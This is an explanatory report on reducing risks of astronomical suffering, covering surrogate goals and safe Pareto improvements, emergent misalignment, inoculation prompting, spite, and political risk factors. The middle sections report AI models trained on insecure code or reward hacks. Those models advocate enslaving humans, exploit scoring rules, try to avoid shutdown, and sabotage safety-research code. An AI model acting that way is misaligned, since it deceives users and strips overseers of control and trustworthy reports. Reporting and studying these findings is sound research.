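Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off, and it is "safe" if this holds whatever the bargaining would otherwise have produced. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. The table shows the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

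| Aliceland's choice (rows), Bobbesia's choice (columns) | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, yield | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both representatives will raise one. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left of the table. Each representative would like to demand the desert while the other yields, but nothing in the game determines which should yield. If both demand it, the countries fight a devastating war, worth −3 to each.

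The two parliaments can improve on this without predicting what their representatives will do. They forbid armies, which leaves the four outcomes in the bottom right. If both sides then demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. The parliaments also tell the representatives to treat that outcome as if it were worth −3 to each country, perhaps by tying their pay to that value. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones, since otherwise an unarmed country could face an armed one.

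The representatives now face the same figures as in the original armed game, so they should make the same choices. If they would have yielded, they still do, and the countries get the same result as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

How much the countries gain depends on how likely war was. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is 1/16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise this payoff to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know or agree on the chance of war to see that the new instructions can't leave either country worse off. This is the main advantage over agreeing on a fair division, which might fail because each side expects the other to give way.

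The proof needs two assumptions. Removing options that a representative would never choose must not change what the representative does, and representatives must play games with the same structure in the same way. If both hold, the instructions make neither country worse off. The proof does not establish whether an AI system would satisfy these assumptions. A representative that knows no war will follow may make bolder demands, unless it actually bases its decisions on the −3 in its instructions.

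The theorem also doesn't guarantee that every conflict has such a harmless substitute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) find more substitutes in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* by letting the players pay each other, destroy some of their own winnings or trade with an outside party. In one example, the players replace a conflict worth −9 to each of them with a lottery worth −2 on average, which has a 5/12 chance of the original conflict and a 7/12 chance of a peaceful outcome worth 3. The other payoffs change in proportion, so the players keep their original incentives and nobody has to pretend that a harmless outcome is terrible. But the original conflict can still happen, which would matter a great deal if it involved astronomical suffering.

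Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that, with outside parties, a safe Pareto improvement exists for nearly every game that is not constant-sum. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no change can help both. In randomly generated games, the new methods found improvements much more often than earlier ones. But random games are not a sample of the conflicts AI systems will face, and the methods need commitments that all sides can trust. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look at promises that are easier to police, such as a promise not to use certain actions. Anyone watching the game can see if a player breaks them.

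### Would AI systems agree to this anyway?

An agreement can benefit everyone and still fail because each party is afraid to sign it. A party that shows it is willing to make conflict less harmful may encourage others to demand more, whether or not they join the agreement. The parties may also prefer different agreements, so that choosing one becomes a new bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, prove that under certain conditions, rational players can overcome these problems when they act through computer programs that can read each other's code. A program willing to renegotiate makes the same demands as it otherwise would, but if these lead to conflict, it proposes a less damaging outcome and accepts it if the other program proposes the same. For example, two AI systems that cannot agree might still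 fight for control, but without the doomsday device that one of them had threatened to use.

DiGiovanni and Clifton show that, under mild conditions on what the players believe about each other, each player always prefers to be willing to renegotiate. Each can also be sure of at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. They prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this. If the armed outcomes were the only ones in the Demand Game, each player would be guaranteed 0, the payoff from giving up the desert, instead of −3 from war.

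The proof assumes that the players commit simultaneously and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that a player doesn't expect others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Real AI systems might commit one after another, hide parts of their code or judge each other by imprecise evidence. The Center on Long-Term Risk has unpublished work suggesting that simultaneous commitment may not be essential, but it also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because a player using it can be exploited.

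The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting, because they would benefit from them. It still argues for working on the subject because the stakes are so high that "probably" may not be good enough. AI systems may become able to make binding commitments before they reason well about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and some commitments would make a later agreement impossible.

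Well-meaning developers could cause the same problem. Suppose a company forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult a human. A misaligned system could use such an exception as an excuse to change its values, so even a safeguard that is easy to add needs careful drafting.

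### How promoting these agreements could backfire

The prospect of a harmless conflict can make people and AI systems bargain more aggressively, much as insurance can make people less careful. In the Demand Game, once the new instructions are in place, Aliceland's parliament gets 1 by demanding the desert if Bobbesia demands it too, and 2 if Bobbesia yields. By yielding, it gets 0 or 1 respectively. Each country therefore does best with a representative who always demands the desert.

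Two such representatives do no harm as long as the agreement holds, since each country gets 1. But if both countries appoint them because they expect a safe Pareto improvement, and the agreement then falls through, the representatives will raise armies and fight the war that the improvement was supposed to prevent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to work out which rules would prevent this. One candidate is that an agent should demand the same whether or not the other side joins the agreement. A stricter rule is that it should demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent can follow the first rule and break the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most others to join, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that nobody would. The Center's researchers have not settled whether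 the stricter rule is necessary.

The answer affects when AI systems should adopt surrogate goals. If a system adopts one before making any other commitments, it will care about threats against the surrogate goal when it decides what to demand, so it will have no reason to provoke them. If it makes its demands first, it may do so knowing that any damage will later fall on a surrogate goal. Companies that delay could therefore lose the chance to use surrogate goals. But trying to keep the option open could delay commitments that would have helped, and the Center lists this among the possible side effects of its work.

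### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues also tested whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with two versions. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version it threatens to spread damaging rumours, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn an equal amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each version to estimate how often a model gave in.

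The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. Another method used three prompts. The model first checked for a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The researchers also tried this with a model trained to do the rewriting. The last method was to fine-tune a model on examples of the desired responses.

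They checked for side effects with 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. For example, Bob would not want his agent to waste resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes.

| Method | Similarity of responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in responses when nobody was making a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation in the prompt | Much the lowest | Just over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, more than 10 without |
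| Fine-tuning | Highest | About 9 points |
| Three separate prompts | Nearly as high | 1 to 5 points |

So a language model can largely treat burnt money as if it were a real harm, with fairly small side effects if the right method is used. But the researchers had to add special instructions to get sensible behaviour. Without them, some models never gave in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as often as to serious ones. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that the three-prompt method yielded usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models tested, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are all far less capable than today's best systems.

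The experiments also had no threatener who could choose between the two threats, so they tested whether the target responds as intended, but not whether anyone would believe its surrogate goal or aim threats at it. And real conflicts will often lack a neat harmless equivalent. If Alice runs hostile adverts, Bob's agent can answer with friendly ones, but if she burns money, there is no obvious equivalent.

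### The proposals to AI companies

The Center on Long-Term Risk had started drafting proposals to AI companies by the end of 2025. In February 2026 it held a workshop on them, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Outside participants told its researchers to clarify the theory further and to look for clear examples of bad behaviour in current models. The agenda published in April accordingly includes plans for a "pitch" that asks companies only for measures that take little effort, such as including good material about safe Pareto improvements in training data. The update does not report that any company has adopted a proposal.

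The Center has since published a short report on early tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out these agreements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how to continue these tests and which mistakes are clear enough to count. The results could persuade companies that the problem exists, but the Center says clear failures may turn up in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining situations. It is also unsure how far results from current models will apply to future ones.

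No experiment or theorem yet shows that this programme lowers s-risks. It would also do so only if several powerful AI systems came into conflict, with enough suffering at stake, and would not adopt safe Pareto improvements unless somebody acted beforehand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the systems would adopt them anyway, and doubling the resources for this work raises it to 81%. The chance of failure then falls from 20% to 19%, which removes a twentieth of the s-risk from conflicts that these agreements could prevent. If such conflicts make up a fifth of all s-risk, the total falls by 1%, the same reduction that the earlier worked case assumed for each doubling of the s-risk budget.

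If the work had only a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, the expected reduction would be 0.1%, as in the less favourable case. No evidence lets anyone choose confidently between these figures. But the example shows that the programme could be worthwhile even if AI systems will probably solve the problem themselves, as long as its supporters can be reasonably confident that it does more good than harm.

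### Malice that nobody asked for

Safe Pareto improvements are meant for agents that would rather avoid conflict, but an AI system might want others to suffer. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems could develop vengeful motives through selection pressures like those that produced them in humans. The Center's other programme studies how malicious behaviour arises in today's language models, which can take on different characters, or personas, depending on how developers train and prompt them.

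In the best-known experiment, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws that it did not mention. The examples contained nothing about harming people or about AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to users.

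The 20% rate comes from eight questions the researchers chose, and the rate was lower on a wider set, so it does not represent ordinary conversation. But the result is hard to explain as general damage from training on bad code, because training on the same code did not produce the broader misalignment when the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the deceptive context in which the assistant supplied the code, as well as from the code itself. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

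Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, found a similar effect with milder training data. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving the task's purpose, for example by filling a poem with the words a careless marker is looking for. The researchers trained several models on more than a thousand harmless examples of this. The models went on to exploit scoring rules in new tasks. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated kinds of misalignment, such as fantasising about dictatorship and trying to avoid shutdown, but the smaller models showed much less of this.

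The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to both studies. It also reports a case study in which emergent misalignment appeared even though none of the training data was misaligned. Developers therefore cannot prevent the problem just by removing harmful examples from the training data. However, these experiments used a higher concentration of unusual examples than commercial training normally would.

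### Inoculation prompting

If training on flawed code does less damage when the user has asked for it, as in the security class, developers might keep a model from learning unwanted behaviour by asking for that behaviour during training and leaving the request out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*, work that the Center led.

Researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added an instruction to the training prompts saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the model still used capital letters but mostly answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training did less to change its default language. A similar instruction, describing the assistant as malicious, greatly reduced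 the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

Anthropic tested the idea under more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025). The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations but did not remove the misalignment from tasks where it acted more independently.

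The researchers tried inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%.

Inoculation could backfire in two ways. A malicious user may find it easier to make a model misbehave if the model has already learned to do so on request. Developers may also take less care to fix the flawed tasks if they think inoculation has made those tasks safe. For an s-risk, how the model responds to an aggressive instruction or a hostile operator may matter more than how it behaves in an ordinary conversation.

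The benefit is also hard to measure. A model that sees the same instruction in every training example may confine everything it learns to conversations with that instruction, including lessons developers wanted it to keep. Some of inoculation's apparent success could then come from weaker learning in general. The titles of two papers in the Center on Long-Term Risk's list for the first half of 2026 reflect this concern and a possible improvement: *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*.

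### Can winning teach spite?

Spite is a willingness to give something up to make someone else worse off. It is more relevant to s-risks than most bad behaviour, because a spiteful AI system might create suffering even when doing so doesn't serve its other goals. Spite would also undermine safe Pareto improvements, because a system that wants its rival to suffer gains nothing from making conflict harmless. If each side values the other's losses as much as its own gains, the conflict becomes constant-sum and no change can benefit both.

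The Center's researchers have studied whether training AI systems on constant-sum games could produce spite. In such a game, if one player gets u, the other gets c − u, where c is a fixed total. A selfish player maximises u. A spiteful player also counts the other's payoff against its own, and so maximises

u − s(c − u) = (1 + s)u − sc,

where s measures the strength of its spite. This is highest exactly when u is highest, so both players make the same moves. Training that rewards winning therefore cannot favour the selfish player over the spiteful one.

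The difference appears only in other situations. Suppose an AI system can choose either a payoff of 5 for both itself and its rival, or 4 for itself and nothing for its rival. A selfish system takes the first option. A spiteful system with s equal to 1 values the first option at 0 and the second at 4, so it gives up 1 to deprive its rival of 5.

This shows that the training allows spite, but not that it causes it. At the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had not yet published its experiments on the question. None of the papers in its list for the first half of 2026 mentions spite or constant-sum games in its title, so there is still no public result showing whether the worry is justified. The Center has, however, decided to focus its work on personas more narrowly on malevolent ones. Publishing methods that succeed in producing spite would itself be risky, because somebody could use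 them deliberately.

### From malicious answers to astronomical suffering

The experiments on emergent misalignment provide stronger evidence than those on surrogate goals, because several research groups have reproduced the effect and inoculation prompting has reduced it in a setting close to commercial training. But they measured the behaviour of current models. A model that says it would like to enslave humanity in one answer and gives harmless cooking advice in the next does not have a stable goal of causing suffering. For a malicious persona like this to cause an s-risk, it would have to survive later training, appear in a system with enormous power and lead that system to keep its victims alive.

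Preventing malice and spite in AI systems could still be valuable if alignment fails. If an AI system takes power out of indifference rather than malice, the chance of extinction may not fall at all, but the chance of an s-risk probably does. Most AI safety work tries to prevent both kinds of takeover. If inoculation prompting makes AI systems less likely to sabotage safety research as well as less malicious, it could lower both risks, and a model of its marginal value should count both benefits.

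The wider field would probably have done much of the work on emergent misalignment anyway. Most of the researchers on the original paper worked outside the Center, and OpenAI and Anthropic soon took up the subject. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced the effect to patterns inside a model that correspond to misaligned personas, and restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless training examples. Other researchers working with Anthropic developed inoculation prompting at about the same time as the Center. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to stop a model from turning malicious after a customer fine-tunes it on flawed code. The Center may have sped up these discoveries, but s-risk funding deserves at most part of the credit for their value.

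The research on spite is less likely to have happened without people worried about s-risks, because few customers yet complain about an AI system harming its rivals. But the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute have supported it with grants, so interest extends beyond organisations that focus on s-risks.

The case that nobody else would do the work is strongest for safe Pareto improvements. Oesterheld and Baumann developed surrogate goals because they were concerned about threats and extreme suffering, and the Center's current or former staff wrote or co-wrote much of the later research. Some of this research now takes place in university computer science departments, where the theory may continue to develop without s-risk funding. Academic interest alone would probably not lead anyone to test AI systems for commitments that rule out these agreements, or to persuade companies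 to prevent such commitments. Extra s-risk money would add most to what others are doing if it funded this testing and persuasion, but they have the least evidence of effectiveness of any part of either programme.

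## Can broader social and political work reduce s-risks?

Surrogate goals and inoculation prompting each address one way AI systems might cause suffering. But if nobody has thought of most s-risks, as Baumann suspects, some work to reduce them should not depend on guessing the right scenario. Just as doctors recommend exercise without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get, some researchers hope to reduce s-risks by changing the social and political conditions that make many of them more likely.

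### Risk factors and protective factors

A risk factor raises the probability or severity of a disaster without being a disaster itself. Baumann describes four in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019):

- Advanced technology, especially for settling space, gives a civilisation the capacity to cause astronomical suffering.
- Too little effort goes into prevention, because people don't foresee the danger, are racing against competitors or don't care about the victims.
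- Weak security and law enforcement leave nobody able to stop those who want to do harm.
- Polarised values make compromise harder and conflicts more likely to escalate.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society's strengths can partly make up for a single weakness. Suppose each factor doubles the risk, starting from 1 in a world with none. Removing one factor would then lower the risk from 16 to 8 in a world with all four, but only from 2 to 1 in a world with one. Work on risk factors would therefore achieve the most where things are already going badly, which may also be where it is hardest to do.

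Magnus Vinding, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Baumann, suggests judging policies by proxies for future suffering, since nobody can observe the suffering itself. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, recommends restating risk factors as protective factors, which are conditions to promote rather than fight. His list includes wider concern for suffering, more cooperation, AI systems that fail safely and safeguards against malevolent people. He thinks most people find it easier to build something than to keep reducing a probability, and that people who have never heard of s-risks may want to help with these aims for other reasons.

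A proxy can also improve while what it stands for does not. For example, countries can sign more treaties without becoming more willing to compromise. Ajantaival warns against pursuing a proxy too single-mindedly, and says that s-risk researchers have no clear consensus on which proxies are best.

### Keeping malevolent people out of power

In 2020, Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, proposed keeping certain people away from positions of great power. By "malevolent" they mean someone with very high levels of at least some of the traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

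- Machiavellianism is manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance.
- Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

A meta-analysis, *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, confirms that the first three traits tend to occur together.

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often seek power and sometimes get it. Once in power, they take greater risks and make threats more readily than other leaders. Such a leader might use advanced AI to make his rule permanent, leaving nobody to restrain him if he were a sadist.

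How common these traits are depends on the measure. The figures below come from *What is malevolence?*, a later review of the evidence.

| Measure | People assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all tests combined | 11,497 adults in Western countries | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, by a checklist that gives weight to criminal behaviour | General adult population | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy, all tests combined | Managers, executives and some other professionals | 12.9% |
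| Narcissistic personality disorder, if at least one symptom causes problems | 43,093 American adults | 6.2% |
| The same, if every symptom counted must cause distress or problems | The same survey | 1.0% |
| Would make some people suffer even at the price of going to hell with them | Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries | Nearly 17% agree |
| Average of at least 4 out of 5 on a general scale of dark traits | Visitors to a website offering the test | About 3% |

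Changing the definition alone changes the estimate for narcissistic personality disorder sixfold. Agreeing with a lurid statement in a questionnaire is also very different from torturing someone. However, people have more reason to hide these traits than to exaggerate them.

There is some evidence that politics attracts such people. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits. Students are a poor comparison for politicians, though, and both groups rated themselves.

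Even if few people are malevolent, spreading power among more people makes it more likely that a malevolent person has some of it, but less likely that they can do whatever they like. If 3% of people were malevolent and ten people chosen at random controlled the most powerful AI systems, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of them was malevolent. With one person in control, the chance would be only 3%, but a malevolent person would then have no equals to hold them back.

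The link between a leader's personality and what happens under his rule is harder to establish. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed malevolent traits and caused enormous harm, but political instability and extreme ideologies may explain much of that harm. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders whose rule ended badly. To support the link, Althaus and Baumann cite people such as Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose within an autocratic system and used his power quite differently, and a finding that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Skvarc et al. (2026) note considerable research showing that dark traits predict antisocial and aggressive behaviour, but traits that predict aggression in general may not predict what a head of government will do. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen the broad conditions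 behind long-term risks "fairly weak".

Althaus and Baumann's main proposal is a test that candidates for the most powerful jobs cannot cheat. Questionnaires would not work because a clever candidate will lie. Former colleagues could rate the candidate, but he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day show whether someone feels pleasure, or no distress, at the sight of others in pain. Althaus and Baumann compare such a test to the vetting for a top-secret security clearance, which would be unacceptable for a routine job. They think the test could be useful even if only a few companies or government departments adopted it.

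Suppose such a test flagged 80% of malevolent candidates and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 candidates, 30 of them malevolent, it would flag 24 malevolent people and 97 innocent ones. Four in five of those flagged would be innocent, which would be intolerable if a positive result ruined someone's reputation. But among those who passed, the proportion of malevolent people would fall from 3% to about 0.7%. That reduction might be worth the unfairness for a handful of jobs with no shortage of good candidates.

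Nobody has built such a test. According to *What is malevolence?*, no existing measure is manipulation-proof. Researchers would also struggle to find suitable people to develop one with, because the malevolent people they can identify have mostly committed crimes or sought treatment. *Reimagining malevolence* adds that current tests pick out the most visibly harmful people, who are not necessarily the most harmful. A psychopath with good self-control may do more damage over the years than an impulsive one who ends up in prison. Progress on a test would therefore be hard to verify within a few years, because the people it most needed to identify would be those every earlier test had missed.

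A trusted test could also backfire, because a government could falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths, or a malevolent leader who controlled the testing could use it to remove his rivals. Supporting whistleblowers, checking candidates' backgrounds more thoroughly and dividing power between institutions restrain bad leaders whatever the source of their behaviour, and require no new science of personality. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours says that work on the problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

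### Widening moral concern

Most incidental s-risks would arise from indifference rather than cruelty. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Sentience Institute co-founder Anthis (2018) therefore wants people to extend moral concern to beings that currently get little of it, such as farmed animals and possible artificial minds. Anthis calls threats to how well future beings live "quality risks" and threats to whether they exist "population risks".

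In a later post, *Brief Thoughts on the Prioritization of Quality Risks*, Anthis argues that more is at stake in quality risks than in extinction risks, because the gap between the best and worst futures is wider than the gap between survival and extinction. But he accepts that this comparison partly reflects how broadly he defines quality risks. He thinks they are clearly more neglected, at least among longtermists, and that tractability is the hardest factor to compare.

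For this work to reduce s-risks, campaigns or research must first change attitudes. Those attitudes must then influence the people who build and govern advanced AI, or the AI systems themselves, when they decide how to treat other minds. A commenter on Anthis's essay doubted that this would often happen, because few routes to an AI dystopia include a point where wider concern would be decisive. People's compassion may make no difference if they lose control of AI, and if they keep control and think carefully, they may extend their concern to digital minds without any campaign.

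For example, if people have a 60% chance of keeping control, and a 70% chance of becoming concerned unprompted if they do, then a campaign can matter in only 18% of futures. That would make the work less than a fifth as valuable as it first appears, unless s-risks are concentrated in those futures. They may well be, since the usual setting for an incidental s-risk is a society that controls powerful technology and does not care about the minds it creates. Human attitudes might also matter after a loss of control if AI systems had learned them in training.

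Attitudes can at least be measured. In a nationally representative survey by the Sentience Institute in 2023, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning sentient AI altogether. A ban would prevent artificial suffering even if its supporters felt no sympathy for machines, so rising sympathy may not be the best thing to measure. *The hidden complexities of “moral circles”* argues that "moral circle" has several meanings and that expanding it could be much more important in some of them than in others. For example, someone may say that chickens matter and still buy the cheapest eggs, so a survey of opinions would show progress that a survey of purchases would not.

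Some AI companies have begun to act on the possibility that their systems have experiences. Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025. That August it gave two of them the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, and in November it promised to preserve its publicly released models. These steps show that a company will take precautions before anyone has settled whether machines can feel. But they cost little, whereas factory farming persists because better treatment would be expensive. Stronger evidence would be a company accepting a slower or less profitable product for the sake of an AI system's welfare.

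80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that research on AI consciousness, if done early enough, could ensure that people count the interests of artificial minds when they make momentous decisions about the future. It also recommends building AI systems that reflect on moral questions and are motivated to act well, and claims that this is no harder in principle than alignment. If AI systems shape the future, their character could matter more than public opinion.

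Changed attitudes may not last, because later generations may reject them. Anthis answers that a change need not persist in its original form as long as it makes the future better on average. For example, a new animal welfare law might fail within a decade but still inspire other countries to pass their own. The danger is a change that provokes an equal reaction in the opposite direction. Campaigning for machine rights could do this if it tied the idea to one political party.

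Compassion can also be exploited, because the more that powerful people or AI systems care about artificial minds, the more useful those minds are as hostages. Baumann acknowledges in a footnote to his list of risk factors that more compassion may increase agential s-risks. How much this matters depends on whether most expected suffering is incidental or agential. Suppose wider concern cuts incidental suffering by 10%. If incidental suffering is four times as large as agential suffering, the work backfires only if it raises agential suffering by more than 40%. If agential suffering is four times as large, the threshold is 2.5%. Surrogate goals and similar bargaining methods are partly meant to reduce this danger, so they complement work on moral concern.

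Concern for AI systems might also make it harder to test, restrict or shut down dangerous ones. This would raise the risk of extinction, so AI welfare work needs to avoid this effect even if its only aim is to reduce suffering.

### Cooperation and lasting totalitarian rule

Some people want others to suffer because they think it is deserved, and more compassion for the innocent will not change their minds. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. Respondents were counted as supporting it if they agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. They made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These national figures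 are rough because the sample was spread over at least six countries. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing to a hypothetical hell, though a fanatical government with advanced AI might be able to build a real one.

The article defines ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty, dividing humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of public and private life. It attributes 30% to other authoritarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. The ten worst atrocities account for most of the deaths, so these percentages depend largely on how the article classifies a few events. Deaths are also an imperfect measure of suffering. North Korea has killed far fewer people in recent decades than Stalin or Mao did, yet most of its 26 million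 inhabitants live in misery.

A lasting totalitarian regime would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition even if it caused little suffering. It would also be an s-risk if it spread through space and tormented its enemies or ignored the suffering of the minds it used. Cooperation between countries could prevent this by making wars and reckless AI races less likely, since both give ruthless leaders opportunities. Strong democratic institutions could stop such leaders from taking power at home.

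Whether such a regime would last is the hardest step to assess. Past ones often defeated themselves. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best physicists, and Mao's Great Leap Forward led to one of the deadliest famines in history. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the only authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today, and together they produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. But AI could remove some of the old weaknesses. A ruler with obedient and highly capable AI systems would depend less on willing soldiers or talented scientists, and could watch everyone for signs of dissent. The article concludes that the worst futures might come from AI that faithfully obeys a fanatic, in which case making AI obedient would not prevent them and could help bring them about.

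Researchers can track some progress in this work from year to year. They can follow democracy indices, which have fallen since about 2004, count treaties, and check whether AI companies protect their models from theft. These indicators don't measure how much the chance of permanent tyranny has changed. But the benefits of success may be unusually lasting. Anthis gives the example of a peace deal between great powers, which could have a large long-term effect even if it broke down within a decade. Its most important benefit would come from holding while countries were first building transformative AI.

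Efforts to strengthen world order could backfire by creating powers that a tyrant would want. Preventing rogue groups from misusing advanced technology may require effective global governance and extensive surveillance. A malevolent leader who took over such a system could make his rule permanent much more easily. Safeguards against capture, such as independent courts and limits on who can command AI systems, would therefore have to be introduced at the same time as the enforcement powers.

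Cooperation may also do little for victims if states promise not to attack one another but leave each free to do as it likes within its own borders. Baumann, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, worries about a future in which defence is so much stronger than attack that outsiders cannot deter a cruel ruler from creating suffering in his own territory. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* likewise considers a future in which fanatics permanently control a small part of the universe. To lower s-risks in such a world, an agreement would need rules about how each party treats the minds under its control, which are much harder to negotiate than a promise of peace.

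### Work that serves both priorities

Preventing wars, AI arms races and coups would lower both extinction risk and s-risk. Keeping reckless people out of power would also lower both, since they are more likely to ignore signs that an AI system is unsafe. In the three-outcome model, suppose a project removes the same small proportion of a 10% extinction risk and a 0.1% s-risk. With ws at 10, about nine-tenths of the project's value comes from preventing extinction. With ws at 1,000, survival is on average worse than an empty universe, so preventing extinction is slightly bad, but the gain from reducing s-risks is about 90 times as large as that loss. People with very different moral views could therefore support the same project.

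People focused on extinction and people focused on s-risks might still disagree about whether broad political work is the best use of their money. Those focused on extinction may find that preventing engineered pandemics does more per dollar. Those focused on s-risks should ask whether more targeted work would remove a larger share of them. Many governments, charities and political movements already promote peace and democracy, and Althaus and Baumann call that area "rather crowded". They see more room for work on the danger of malevolent people gaining control of advanced technology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* similarly rates preventing AI-enabled coups and the theft of powerful models as more promising than general political reform.

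Widening moral concern overlaps least with preventing extinction. Persuading people to care more about animals or digital minds does not make an engineered virus less deadly, so a donor who funds this work instead of pandemic prevention is choosing to prioritize s-risks over extinction risk. The case for that choice depends heavily on whether the people who control advanced AI would otherwise remain indifferent to the minds it creates.

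## Is extreme suffering easier to avoid than extinction?

None of the s-risk programmes described so far can yet show that it has lowered the risk. Some supporters still see a general reason to expect success. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compare creating a future with vast happiness and little suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, because nearly everything has to go right. Avoiding the worst futures could be easier, since any other future counts as success.

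One objection is that if kind and capable people end up in control, they will probably be able to create far more happiness than there would be suffering left to prevent. Even someone who gives suffering somewhat more weight might therefore prefer to work towards utopia. Althaus and Gloor reply that achieving utopia may be more valuable than preventing suffering but is also much harder. For AI safety, they suggest that researchers first rule out the worst ways a system could fail, instead of relying on everything going right.

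How many possible futures count as good depends on the moral view. If a good future requires freedom, friendship, justice and decent treatment of digital minds, a society could get most of these right and still fail to reach one. More futures would be good enough for someone content with any universe full of pleasure.

### Extinction is also something to miss

This argument compares s-risk work with building utopia, but people who work on extinction are also trying to prevent a bad outcome, the end of humanity. They can succeed without knowing what humanity should do with its future. Because utopia is a small target, the argument favors either kind of prevention over building utopia, but it doesn't favor s-risk work over extinction work.

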